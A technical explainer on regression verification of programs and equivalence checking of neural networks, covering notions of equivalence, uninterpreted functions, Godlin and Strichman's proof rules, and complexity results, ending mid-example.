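# From regression verification of programs to equivalence checking of neural networks

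## Checking a new version against the old one

Regression verification aims to prove that a new version of a program behaves like the old one. It is a form of differential program analysis, which compares two versions of a program either to prove them equivalent or to find where they differ. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman at the Technion coined the name and began with C programs. Researchers have since extended the problem to neural networks, where an engineer who shrinks, retrains or re-implements a network wants proof that its behaviour has not changed in any way that matters.

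Programmers intend most changes to be harmless, but these changes often cause faults. A fix for one path through the code can change an output that another part of the program reads, and if no test runs that part, the program ships with the fault. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of post-release fixes in major operating systems were incorrect.

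Teams usually check a new version by regression testing. They keep a set of inputs, run the new version on them and compare the outputs with those of the old version. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, describe this as a kind of induction, in which developers check the program while it is still small and simple, then check each version against the one before. When two outputs differ, a person decides whether the difference is a bug or an intended change. If it is intended, the new output goes into the test database as the correct one. Nobody has to write a formal specification or understand the code deeply, which largely explains why the method is so popular.

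A test suite can miss differences on inputs it doesn't include. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often this happens. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python programs from three benchmarks without changing what the programs do, then ran each original and its rewrite on one or two thousand generated inputs. Of 3,538 rewrites, 933 differed from the original on at least one input, and 202 of those (about 21%) passed every test in the benchmark's own suite. Longer suites did not help, as the benchmark with 21 tests per problem missed a slightly larger share than the one with eight. The models, which included GPT-4o, are well behind the current best, so the rate of bad rewrites has probably fallen, but the gap in the test suites has little to do with which model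 wrote the code. The generated inputs are also only a sample, so they can miss differences too.

Functional verification tries to prove that a program meets a written specification on every input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved that a small routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Factorial can be defined in one line, but most code has no such simple definition, and Strichman and Godlin remark that describing what a piece of code should do is often as hard as writing it. Specifications are even harder to write for neural networks. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a picture, which is why people train networks to do it. We can therefore prove only partial properties of a single network, such as robustness, which means that a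 small change to the input does not change the output.

Version comparison covers all inputs, as functional verification does, but uses the old version as the reference instead of a specification. Godlin and Strichman (2013), in *Regression verification*, gave three reasons to expect this to be easier in practice than functional verification. First, nobody has to specify what the program should do. Second, the problem splits naturally into smaller ones, so it takes less computation. Third, for most loops and recursive functions that occur in practice, the fact needed for an inductive proof is simply that the two versions agree so far, so it is available automatically. They built a proof rule for recursive functions on this third point.

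The second reason is more promising. Strichman and Godlin wanted the effort needed for a proof to depend only on the differences between the versions and the code those differences affect, not on the size of the programs. Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014) make the same argument in *Automating Regression Verification*. Edits are often local, so two large and complicated programs may need only a small proof if they are nearly alike. Hardware designers had already found that comparing two circuits is easier in practice than proving properties of one. Program equivalence is still undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of programs, and the claim that comparison is easier is about the pairs programmers actually produce.

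The argument about specifications is stronger for networks than for programs. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note that specifying what a network should do is at best a partly solved problem, whereas "the new network's outputs stay within 0.1 of the old one's" is a complete mathematical statement. If someone has already validated the old network, proving such a statement gives some reason to trust the new one too.

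Sayedoff and Strichman (2022) note in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* that the old version may have the same problem as the new one, in which case the proof of equivalence succeeds and the bug remains. Equivalence to the old version is therefore a weaker guarantee than meeting a specification. A strict equivalence check also fails when the new version fixes a bug, because the fix changes the program's behavior. A proof about outputs doesn't cover speed or how the program interacts with the operating system, which is why Felsing and colleagues present regression verification as an addition to testing, not a replacement.

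### One program with one assertion

There is a simple way to turn a question about two programs into a question about one. Put both versions in the same file, rename whatever clashes, and add a main function:

```
main() {
  i = any_value();
  assert(f_old(i) == f_new(i));
}
```

Here `any_value()` stands for an arbitrary input, so a verifier must consider every value of `i`. If the assertion can never fail, the two functions are partially equivalent, meaning that they return equal outputs whenever they receive equal inputs and both terminate. Any tool that checks assertions in a single program can check this one. Strichman and Godlin used CBMC, a checker for C that unrolls every loop up to a bound chosen by the user and translates the result into a logical formula. A solution that satisfies both this formula and the negated assertion gives an input on which the versions differ. If there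 is no solution, and the bounds were high enough, the versions agree on every input. The same construction works for neural networks. Feeding one input to both networks and subtracting their outputs gives a single product network, whose output should be close to zero.

A general-purpose verifier does not use the most useful fact available, which is that the two versions are nearly the same. Suppose both versions sort a list and then compute a total, and the programmer has changed only the last line. The verifier has to characterise the sorting in each version separately and then prove that the two descriptions match. If it treated the sorting as common to both, it would have almost nothing left to prove.

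Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, showed that verifiers built for single networks can fail to prove two networks equivalent even when they are identical. They joined a network to an exact copy of itself, so that the difference between the outputs was always zero, and tested two respected verifiers on the combined network. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly cannot prove the claim however long it runs. Their own tool, ReluDiff, pairs each neuron with its counterpart and tracks the difference between the two, and it finished in less than a second. Most of the methods for comparing programs also recover the similarity between versions. They replace matched functions with a shared symbol or interleave the two versions into a product program, so that the verifier processes corresponding steps together.

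### The basic tools

These methods draw on a small stock of techniques from program verification. The workhorse is the SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or establishes that none exist. Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, open with a schoolbook puzzle. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now:

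```
a + 10 = 2b
b + 22 = 2a
```

To prove a claim with a solver, one asserts the claim's negation and checks whether the solver answers "unsatisfiable". Suppose the old version returns `2*x + 2` and the new one returns `2*(x + 1)`. One then gives the solver the constraint that these two expressions differ. No integer x satisfies it, so the versions are equivalent.

Symbolic execution produces such constraints from code. An ordinary run takes one input down one path. A symbolic run starts with a symbol in place of the input and follows many paths, and for each of them, as *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) explains, the engine maintains a formula recording the branches taken and a store of symbolic values for the variables. Take this fragment:

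```
if (x > 0) y = x;
else       y = 0;
```

A ReLU has two paths. The first has the path condition x > 0 and outputs x, and the second has the path condition x ≤ 0 and outputs 0. An SMT solver can discard any path whose condition no input satisfies.

Sometimes it is better not to look inside a function at all. An uninterpreted function is a symbol with no definition, about which the solver may use a single fact: equal arguments give equal results. Logicians call that property congruence, and TU Graz's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2023) lists it among the axioms of the theory. Suppose the two versions are

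```
old:  return h(x) + 1;
new:  return 1 + h(x);
```

where `h` is a thousand lines long and the same in both. With `h` as an uninterpreted function, the proof takes one step. There is a price. If `h` squares its argument and the new version calls `h(-x)`, the versions are still equal, but congruence does not imply it, and the proof fails.

Loops need something else, since no finite list of paths covers a loop that may run any number of times. An invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and that each pass through the loop preserves. It therefore holds at the end, however many passes there were. In the loop

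```
i = 0; s = 0;
while (i < n) { i = i + 1; s = s + i; }
```

the statement 2s = i(i + 1) is an invariant. Someone, or some tool, has to come up with it, and for real code this is often the hardest part of a proof. Comparing versions can make it much easier. To show that a loop is equivalent to a copy of itself, Felsing and colleagues observe, it is enough to use the invariant that corresponding variables are equal, regardless of what the loop computes.

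A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Neither property is enough alone, since a tool that always answers "not proved" is sound but useless, and one that always answers "equivalent" is complete but wrong whenever the versions differ. Because the general problem is undecidable, tools for comparing programs mostly give up completeness and keep soundness. When such a tool fails to find a proof, the versions may differ, or the method may have been too coarse to prove them equivalent.

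Coarseness usually comes from over-approximation, which means computing a set that contains every value a program could produce and perhaps some that it could not. Intervals are the simplest case. Paulsen and colleagues take an input x between −1 and 1 and two functions:

```
old:  f(x)  = 2.1x,  so f(x)  lies in [-2.1, 2.1]
new:  f'(x) = 2x,    so f'(x) lies in [-2, 2]
```

Subtracting one interval from the other gives [−4.1, 4.1] for the difference. The true difference is 0.1x, which stays within [−0.1, 0.1]. The computed interval is sound because it contains every possible value, but it is 41 times too wide because interval subtraction does not account for both functions receiving the same x. The one-assertion program is wasteful in the same way, and here the waste appears with just a single multiplication.

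The networks in this line of work are mostly ReLU networks. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In Albarghouthi's smallest example the whole network computes max(0, 2x + 1). The unit is on when x is above −1/2 and off below. An activation pattern is the record of which units are on and which are off for a given input, and *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) writes it as a string of ones and zeros. Put a second unit beside the first:

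```
unit 1: max(0, 2x + 1)    unit 2: max(0, -x)
x = 1 gives pattern 10;   x = -1 gives pattern 01
```

A ReLU acts like the `if` statement in the symbolic execution example, and an activation pattern corresponds to a path through a program. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear formula plus a constant. However, the number of possible patterns can double with every unit, and real networks have many units.

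### Three ways a network changes

The first kind of change perturbs the weights. Quantization rounds them so that they take less memory (1.9 might become 2), and pruning removes the connections that seem to matter least. Both alter the old weights by a definite rule. Experiments in *MUC-G4* (2025), a method for reusing proofs about a network after compression, suggest that quantization leaves most ReLU units in the same on or off state, while pruning may change the state of more units.

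Engineers usually justify such compression by comparing accuracy before and after, but this can miss changes in individual answers. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed language models and their originals. In 145 of them the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those 145 the compressed model got a different set of questions right. Comparing accuracy scores is therefore a weaker check than even ordinary regression testing, which compares the outputs one by one.

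The second kind is retraining, which can change every weight, with no rounding rule to limit how far. The first two kinds often occur together, since engineers commonly prune a network and then retrain it to recover the lost accuracy.

In the third kind, the weights stay the same and the code that computes with them changes. This code is typically a GPU kernel, a function that runs on thousands of parallel threads of a graphics processor. Both versions are again ordinary programs, and *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) compares them by symbolic execution. But a faster kernel often adds the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then changes the last digits of the result. Tests therefore have to allow small discrepancies, and they can miss a bug whose effect is within that tolerance. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026)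 examined AI-written kernels that had all passed such tests and found two that were wrong.

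## What counts as equivalent

One version of a program can hang on inputs that another version handles, even if the two return the same value whenever both return. Whether they count as equivalent depends on the definition. Most definitions for programs differ in how they treat runs that never end, while those for neural networks differ mainly in how far apart two outputs may be.

### Six notions for programs

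*Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures* (Godlin and Strichman, 2008) distinguishes six relations between two programs that receive the same inputs.

1. Partial equivalence: if both programs terminate, they return the same value.
2. Mutual termination: one program terminates if and only if the other does.
3. Reactive equivalence: both programs emit the same sequence of outputs.
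4. k-equivalence: the outputs agree on all runs in which no loop repeats more than k times and no recursion goes deeper than k calls.
5. Total equivalence: the programs are partially equivalent and both terminate.
6. Full equivalence: the programs are partially equivalent and mutually terminate.

A function's inputs include the global variables it reads, and its outputs include the ones it changes. The definitions also assume deterministic programs. A function that returns a random number is not even partially equivalent to itself, because two runs on the same input can return different values.

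Partial equivalence is the most common choice, according to Sayedoff and Strichman, but two programs can satisfy it for the wrong reason. Suppose a programmer changes one comparison in a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n:

```
old:  int sum(int n) { if (n <= 0) return 0;  return n + sum(n - 1); }
new:  int sum(int n) { if (n == 0) return 0;  return n + sum(n - 1); }
```

For n = 3, both versions return 6. For n = −1, the old version returns 0, while the new one calls itself with −2, −3 and so on, and never returns (if we ignore the limits of machine integers). Whenever both versions return, their results match, so they are partially equivalent, even though the edit introduced a serious bug. By the same logic, a program that always hangs is partially equivalent to every program.

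A check for mutual termination would find this bug, but mutual termination ignores outputs, so it holds even between `return 0` and `return 1`. Full equivalence requires both partial equivalence and mutual termination. It does not require the programs to stop, so the new `sum` is fully equivalent to an exact copy of itself. The two are not totally equivalent, because both hang on negative numbers. Proving that two programs are fully equivalent and that one of them terminates is enough to establish total equivalence.

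k-equivalence is what a bounded checker such as CBMC can establish. It does not expose the bug in `sum` for any k, because the runaway calls exceed every depth limit and so drop out of the comparison. It can also miss differences in outputs. If two loops behave alike for 100 passes and differ on the 101st, they are 100-equivalent.

Some programs are not supposed to stop. An operating system keeps reading inputs and emitting outputs for as long as the machine is on, and Godlin and Strichman call such programs reactive. The other definitions can be useless here:

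```
old:  while (true) { x = read(); print(x); }
new:  while (true) { x = read(); print(x + 1); }
```

Neither program returns on any input, so they are partially equivalent and also mutually terminate. They are therefore fully equivalent, although every number they print is different. They are not reactively equivalent, because reactive equivalence compares the printed sequences, which differ at the first output.

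None of the six relations suits a change that is meant to alter behaviour, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Conditional equivalence handles these cases by comparing the versions only on inputs that satisfy a stated condition. Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues, in *Mutual Summaries*, give the example of a function that evaluates arithmetic expressions. The new version has an extra argument, `isU`, which switches it to unsigned arithmetic. With the switch off, nothing should have changed:

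```
(x1 = x2 and not isU)  implies  result1 = result2
```

For a bug fix, the condition would exclude the inputs that triggered the bug. A careless choice of condition can make the proof worthless. For example, if no input satisfies the condition, any two programs are conditionally equivalent. Relative correctness is a looser alternative that does not compare outputs and requires only that the new version satisfy every assertion that the old one satisfies.

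### Notions for networks

Most networks in this literature are feed-forward, meaning that data passes through a fixed sequence of layers once. Such a network produces an output for every input, so partial, full and total equivalence all reduce to one condition, f(x) = f′(x) for every input x. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos et al., 2022) calls this strict equivalence. Two networks with different weights can satisfy it, since max(0, 2x) and 2·max(0, x), for example, are the same function.

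Exact equality is rarely the aim after quantization or retraining. If an engineer rounds the single weight in f(x) = 2.1x to 2, the outputs agree only at x = 0, but the engineer wants to know whether they changed much. Similarly, *SimCert* (2026) describes the aim of pruning as maintaining good performance, which does not require identical outputs. Retraining changes the outputs on purpose. An exact check would find a difference between nearly every original network and its modified version, which the engineer already expected.

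Epsilon-equivalence allows small differences. Two networks are epsilon-equivalent on a set of inputs X if

```
‖f(x) − f'(x)‖ < ε    for every x in X
```

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers. The choice of norm can change whether two networks count as equivalent. Eleftheriadis and colleagues take two classifiers that output (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) on some input. The largest single difference is 0.1, the Euclidean distance is about 0.12, and the sum of the absolute differences is 0.2. With ε = 0.15, the outputs are close enough by the first two measures but not by the third. The examples below use the largest single difference, known as the maximum norm.

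Users of a classifier usually care more about the chosen class than the scores, so top-1 equivalence requires only that both networks give their highest score to the same class for every x in X. In *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz studied both definitions because engineers often shrink networks to fit the limited memory of embedded and mobile devices. Eleftheriadis and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which the first k classes must appear in the same order. In their example, both classifiers rank class 2 highest, then class 1, then class 3, so they agree on that input for every k.

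When classes tie for the highest score, Eleftheriadis and colleagues pick the one with the lowest number. Teuber and colleagues instead require every class with the highest score in the old network to also have the highest score in the new one. The new network can therefore add tied classes but not remove any, so the relation can hold in one direction and fail in the other.

### Why networks need an input region

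The set X in these definitions is usually a bounded region, often a box that sets a minimum and maximum for each input. Without such limits, epsilon-equivalence would almost never hold. Between −1 and 1, the functions 2.1x and 2x are epsilon-equivalent for any ε above 0.1, but their difference exceeds any ε once x is large enough. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so where two of them have different slopes far from the origin, the difference between their outputs also grows without bound.

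Many of the excluded inputs need no guarantee because they are meaningless, such as pixel values outside the range 0 to 255. The region restricts the inputs, as the condition does in conditional equivalence. Comparisons of programs often need such a restriction too. Godlin and Strichman, for example, compare two functions for the greatest common divisor only on positive integers.

Choosing a region that is both useful and small enough for a proof is harder. Many benchmarks take a known image and let every pixel vary slightly, which gives a box of possible inputs. A proof on that box covers only near-copies of one image, and Teuber and colleagues cite criticism that such boxes are not necessarily meaningful. On large regions, however, they expect top-1 equivalence to fail in most cases, since pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere.

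They propose to drop the inputs on which the old network was unsure. A classifier usually turns its scores z into confidences with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials:

```
confidence in class i  =  exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_n))
```

The new network is δ-top-1 equivalent to the old one if it chooses the same class on every input where the old network's confidence is at least δ, which must be one half or more. With δ = 0.9, the new network may assign any class to an input that the old one classified with 60% confidence. The definition assumes that the old network's confidence is meaningful. This assumption is weaker than it seems, because the old network is already the trusted reference. Teuber and colleagues also wanted a property that difference bounds would help to prove, since these bounds do not help with plain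 top-1 equivalence.

Even this weaker property often fails. Teuber and colleagues trained small classifiers for particle collisions at CERN, removed between 10% and 50% of their units and retrained them briefly. Their tool searched regions of several sizes, with thresholds from 0.5 up to 0.9999999, and found a real violation in 1,427 of 1,600 cases. Some pruned networks had lost about half their accuracy, so they should fail under any sensible definition of equivalence. The count is therefore little evidence about careful compression. A very high threshold can also make the guarantee nearly empty, because few inputs in the region may reach it.

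### Close scores, different classes

Two networks can be epsilon-equivalent and still choose different classes. Suppose ε = 0.1 and some input produces these scores:

```
        cat     dog
old     2.04    2.00    chooses cat
new     1.98    2.02    chooses dog
```

The scores differ by 0.06 and 0.02, well within the tolerance, but the class changes because cat had only a narrow lead in the old network's scores. Conversely, if the old scores are (9, 1) and the new ones are (1.1, 1), the class is the same but one score has moved by 7.9. Neither property implies the other, and Teuber and colleagues found cases where the two verdicts differed when they tested both properties on pruned networks that classify handwritten digits.

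An epsilon-equivalence proof also guarantees that the class stays the same if the winning margin, the gap between the highest score and the next, is large enough. In the worst case, the highest score falls by ε and the next rises by ε. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) includes a general lemma that the margin changes by at most twice the largest difference between the two networks' scores. With ε = 0.1, the class therefore cannot change on any input where the old network's margin is at least 0.2, but in the example the margin was only 0.04.

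Teuber and colleagues show that confidence also guarantees a margin. If the old network's confidence is at least δ, its winning score exceeds every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. Together with the lemma, this links the definitions. If two networks are epsilon-equivalent with ε = 1, measured on the scores before softmax, then no score gap shrinks by more than 2, so the networks must agree on every input in the region that the old one classified with at least 90% confidence. The threshold could be as low as about 88%, where the guaranteed margin is exactly 2.

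### Small differences add up

A team that checks each version only against the previous one is counting on transitivity. If version 1 matches version 0, and version 2 matches version 1, then version 2 should match version 0. Exact equality has this property, and so does top-1 equivalence. Epsilon-equivalence does not. Suppose ε = 0.1 and every update raises the output by 0.09:

```
version 0:   f(x) = x
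version 1:   f(x) = x + 0.09
version 2:   f(x) = x + 0.18
...
version 10:  f(x) = x + 0.90
```

Each version is epsilon-equivalent to the one before, but version 2 is already too far from version 0. The triangle inequality limits how bad this can get, since the total change is never larger than the sum of the individual changes:

```
‖f_0(x) − f_n(x)‖  ≤  ‖f_0(x) − f_1(x)‖ + ... + ‖f_(n−1)(x) − f_n(x)‖  <  n·ε
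```

After ten updates with ε = 0.1, the output is guaranteed to have moved by less than 1.0. In this example it has moved by 0.9, and updates of 0.099 would move it by 0.99, so a tighter bound would require more information about the updates. Real updates may partly cancel out, but the ten separate proofs don't establish whether they do. If the tolerances differ between updates, the bound is their sum. It holds only for inputs that lie in the region of every proof.

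The team can divide a fixed error tolerance among the updates. To stay within 0.1 of the original after ten updates, it would have to prove each one to within 0.01. Alternatively, it can compare every new version with version 0, which keeps the guarantee at ε however many updates there are. But later versions resemble the original less and less, and Teuber and colleagues found that their method's advantage shrinks as the weights become more different.

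δ-top-1 equivalence is not transitive either. Take δ = 0.9 and an input that version 0 classifies as a cat with 95% confidence. Version 1 also chooses cat, but with 60% confidence, and version 2 chooses dog. The first comparison succeeds because the classes match. The second ignores this input, because version 1 was not confident enough. Both proofs can succeed while version 2 contradicts a confident answer of the original.

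Partial equivalence of programs has a similar problem because it is not transitive. If the first version returns 0, the second hangs and the third returns 1, both neighbouring pairs are partially equivalent, but the first and third versions are not. A team would notice a version that always hangs, but could miss one that hangs only on a few rare inputs, and the first and third versions could then differ on those inputs. Full equivalence is transitive, which is one practical reason to prove mutual termination as well.

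### How hard it is to decide

A short example shows why partial equivalence is undecidable. Let P be any program at all:

```
old:  return 0;
new:  run P;  return 1;
```

If P stops, the new version returns 1 and the two versions differ. If P runs forever, they are partially equivalent. An algorithm that could always decide partial equivalence could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Loops and recursion cause the difficulty, because running P for any finite number of steps cannot rule out that it will stop later.

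Limiting the loops removes this obstacle. Of their six relations, Godlin and Strichman call only k-equivalence decidable, assuming that each variable has finitely many possible values. Sayedoff and Strichman note that verification is decidable for flat programs, which have no loops or recursion. Such a program has finitely many paths, and a solver can examine each one.

Since each ReLU acts like an `if`, a feed-forward ReLU network is effectively a flat program. Two networks with m ReLUs in total have at most 2^m joint activation patterns, and both networks are linear within each pattern. If the input region is a polytope, such as a box, we can use linear programming to check in polynomial time whether two outputs can differ by ε or more within a pattern. Checking at most 2^m patterns therefore either finds a violation or rules one out.

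Solving a linear program for each of the 2^m patterns is infeasible when m is large. Kleine Büning and colleagues handled a pair of small digit classifiers with 84 ReLU units in total, which gives 2^84, or about 2 × 10^25, patterns. Solvers have to avoid checking most of these patterns, many of which no input can produce.

If two networks are not equivalent, the right activation pattern is short evidence of this, and one can check it by solving a few linear programs. Problems with such quickly checkable evidence for a "yes" answer belong to the class NP, so "is there a violation?" is in NP. The opposite question, "is there no violation?", is in coNP. If it is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, it is coNP-complete, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

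In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved that epsilon-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. In a later paper on differential verification, Teuber and colleagues proved the same for top-1 equivalence over a polytope. They also showed that δ-top-1 equivalence is coNP-hard, but did not show that it is in coNP, because softmax contains exponentials, so the search for a violation is no longer a linear program.

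These results describe the worst case, so they are a poor guide to how long a particular proof will take. Eleftheriadis and colleagues translated both networks into constraints for an SMT solver. This method always reaches the right answer in principle, but it did not scale to networks of the size commonly used for handwritten digits. Teuber and colleagues' tool splits the input region into smaller and smaller boxes and may never reach an answer, but in their experiments it proved epsilon-equivalence in more cases than the complete solvers they compared it with.

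## Regression verification: replacing proven functions with a shared symbol

Loops and recursion make program equivalence undecidable, so Godlin and Strichman's method removes them before passing the code to a solver. It compares the two versions of a program one pair of functions at a time and replaces the calls inside each pair with uninterpreted functions. This leaves two short pieces of code that the solver can compare completely. Their Regression Verification Tool (RVT) does this for C programs. Recursive calls need the most care because the method has to assume they are equivalent before it has proved that they are.

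### From Hoare's rule to a rule for two functions

Godlin and Strichman adapted a rule that Tony Hoare published in 1971 for proving facts about a single recursive function. Let {p} f {q} mean that if p is true before a call to f, then q is true after the call returns. Hoare's rule is

```
{p} call f {q}   ⊢   {p} body of f {q}
--------------------------------------
            {p} call f {q}
```

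The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its left is enough to prove the one on its right. To prove a claim about f, we assume it for the recursive calls and prove it for the body. Take the original `sum` from the earlier example:

```
int sum(int n) { if (n <= 0) return 0;  return n + sum(n - 1); }
```

Let p be "n ≥ 0" and q be "the result is n(n + 1)/2". If n is 0, the body returns 0, as claimed. Otherwise we assume that `sum(n - 1)` returns (n − 1)n/2. The body then returns n + (n − 1)n/2, which equals n(n + 1)/2.

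This reasoning is induction on the depth of the calls, so it isn't circular. `sum(0)` makes no further calls, so the proof about the body holds there without any assumption. That result justifies the assumption used for `sum(1)`, the result for `sum(1)` justifies the one used for `sum(2)`, and so on.

For two versions f and f′, Godlin and Strichman fix p as "the inputs are equal" and q as "the outputs are equal". If "agree" stands for partial equivalence, the rule becomes

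```
calls to f and f' agree   ⊢   bodies of f and f' agree
------------------------------------------------------
                    f and f' agree
```

The induction works as before, except that it now covers two runs at once. At the deepest level neither function makes a call, so the proof about the bodies applies directly, and each level above relies on the one below. A run that never ends has no deepest level, so the induction covers only runs that terminate, and the rule proves only partial equivalence.

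Hoare's rule requires someone to find q, which is hard for most functions, whereas the rule for two functions uses the same p and q for every pair. These are usually strong enough, because if both versions make their recursive calls with the same arguments, the proof for the rest of the body only has to assume that the results are equal. The same fact serves as the invariant for a loop once RVT has turned the loop into a recursive function.

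### A worked pair

Godlin and Strichman illustrate the rule with two functions that compute the greatest common divisor. Veitsman (2016), in *Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification*, gives them in C, here slightly condensed:

```
old:  int gcd1(int a, int b) {
        int g;
        if (b == 0) g = a;
        else { a = a % b;  g = gcd1(b, a); }
        return g;
      }

new:  int gcd2(int x, int y) {
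        int z = x;
        if (y > 0) z = gcd2(y, z % y);
        return z;
      }
```

The operator `%` gives the remainder of a division. The two versions test their second argument differently, and they disagree on negative numbers. For example, `gcd1(5, -3)` returns −1 and `gcd2(5, -3)` returns 5. We therefore compare them only on non-negative integers. The arguments of the recursive calls are then also non-negative.

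RVT first replaces both recursive calls with the same uninterpreted function, H:

```
old:  if (b == 0) g = a;  else { a = a % b;  g = H(b, a); }
new:  z = x;  if (y > 0) z = H(y, z % y);
```

H satisfies the rule's assumption by congruence. H can be any function, including the one that `gcd1` and `gcd2` compute, so a proof that holds for every H also holds for the real functions.

What remains has no loops or recursion, so a verifier can translate it into a formula. The old version assigns a new value to `a`, and the formula needs a separate name, a1, for that value. Without some trivial copies of variables, the two bodies become

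```
T_old:  (b = 0 → g = a)  ∧  (b ≠ 0 → (a1 = a mod b  ∧  g = H(b, a1)))
T_new:  (y > 0 → z = H(y, x mod y))  ∧  (y ≤ 0 → z = x)
```

and the claim to prove is

```
(a = x  ∧  b = y  ∧  T_old  ∧  T_new)  →  g = z
```

The claim is easy to check by hand. If b = 0, then g = a and z = x, which are equal because a = x. If b > 0, then g = H(b, a mod b) and z = H(y, x mod y). The arguments are equal, so the results are equal by congruence.

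The proof uses no number theory, whereas a proof that `gcd1` returns the greatest common divisor would need the fact that a and b have the same common divisors as b and a mod b.

To prove mutual termination, Godlin and Strichman add a second rule. It requires the two functions to be partially equivalent and to make the same calls, under the same conditions and with the same arguments. For the two gcd functions this means checking that

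```
(y > 0  ↔  b ≠ 0)   and   (y > 0  →  (b = y  ∧  a mod b = x mod y))
```

Both parts hold for non-negative integers. If one function recursed forever, the other would have to make the same endless chain of calls, so either both stop or neither does. Proving that a single program terminates usually requires a quantity that shrinks with every call, but this rule doesn't require one. Together, the two rules establish full equivalence.

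### Working up the call graph

Real programs contain many functions that call each other. RVT starts by turning every loop into a recursive function. For example, if the program later uses only `s`, the loop

```
while (i < n) { s = s + i;  i = i + 1; }
```

becomes a call to

```
int loop(int i, int s, int n) {
  if (i < n) return loop(i + 1, s + i, n);
  return s;
}
```

RVT then pairs functions in the old version with functions in the new one. Paired functions must take and return the same types of values. RVT can inline an unpaired function, which means copying its body into the functions that call it.

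Next, RVT works through both call graphs from the bottom, starting with functions that call no others. Whenever it proves a pair equivalent, it replaces all later calls to either function with one shared uninterpreted function. Veitsman traces the process on a small program, assuming that every proof succeeds:

| Step | Pair | What RVT does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f3 | Marks the pair equivalent because the code is identical |
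| 2 | f4 | Marks the pair equivalent because the code is identical |
| 3 | f6 | Proves the bodies equivalent |
| 4 | f2 | Replaces calls to f3 and f4 with shared symbols, inlines f7 (which exists only in the new version) and compares what remains |
| 5 | f5 | Replaces calls to f6 and f5's calls to itself, then compares what remains |
| 6 | f1 | Replaces all calls to proven pairs and compares what remains |

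The order matters because two functions with identical code can still behave differently if the functions they call have changed. When functions call each other in a cycle, there is no lowest one to start from, so RVT treats them as a group. It assumes that calls to the old and new versions of each function in the group return the same results for the same inputs, then checks each pair of bodies. The conclusion holds only if all the checks succeed.

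For each check, RVT passes CBMC a one-assertion program like the one shown earlier. This program has no loops or calls left to unroll, so CBMC covers every run. Each check is about as large as two function bodies, however large the programs being compared are.

How hard a check is depends more on the operations in it than on its length. Godlin and Strichman note that even a short function can be hard for CBMC if it multiplies two integers, because CBMC translates arithmetic into formulas about individual bits.

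Strichman and Godlin extend congruence to global variables. If two calls receive equal arguments and the global variables they read are equal, then their return values and the global variables they write are equal too. Pointers are harder to handle because the two versions may build identical lists at different memory addresses. A useful check therefore has to compare the structures the pointers lead to rather than the addresses.

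An edit can also affect functions far from it. Once a function has changed, RVT cannot replace it with a shared symbol unless it proves the old and new bodies equivalent. If that proof fails, the problem spreads to the function's callers, then to their callers, up to the main function. Even if the proof fails for the main function, RVT still leaves a list of equivalent function pairs lower down, which helps a team decide which tests to rerun. In a retrained neural network, every weight may have changed, so there may be nothing left to replace with a shared symbol.

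Godlin and Strichman reviewed a well-known catalogue of refactorings, which are edits that reorganise code without changing what it does. They expect their rules to handle any change that stays within one function and does not move code between iterations of a loop. Such changes include simplifying a condition, renaming an intermediate result and replacing recursion with a loop. With inlining, the rules also cover moving code into a new function. They do not cover splitting one loop into two, because that turns one recursive function into two, and one of them has no counterpart in the other version.

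### When the shared symbol is too general

An uninterpreted function may return any value, including values that the real function never returns. Godlin and Strichman give an example based on adding the numbers from 1 to n:

```
old:  if (n <= 0) r = 0;  else { r = F(n - 1);  r = n + r; }
new:  if (n <= 0) r = 0;  else { r = F(n - 1);  if (r >= 0) r = n + r; }
```

The extra test always succeeds, because the sum is never negative. But when RVT replaces F with an uninterpreted function, the solver can let it return −5. The old version then adds n and the new one does not, so the proof fails although the functions are equivalent.

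Veitsman narrows the symbol by first estimating what the real function can return. The estimate starts by allowing every integer as the result of the recursive call, works out which values the body could then return, and repeats the calculation with those values until nothing changes. Consider this pair:

```
old:  if (n <= 0) return 1;  if (f(n - 1) < 0) return 2;  return 5;
new:  if (n <= 0) return 1;  if (f(n - 1) < 0) return 4;  return 5;
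```

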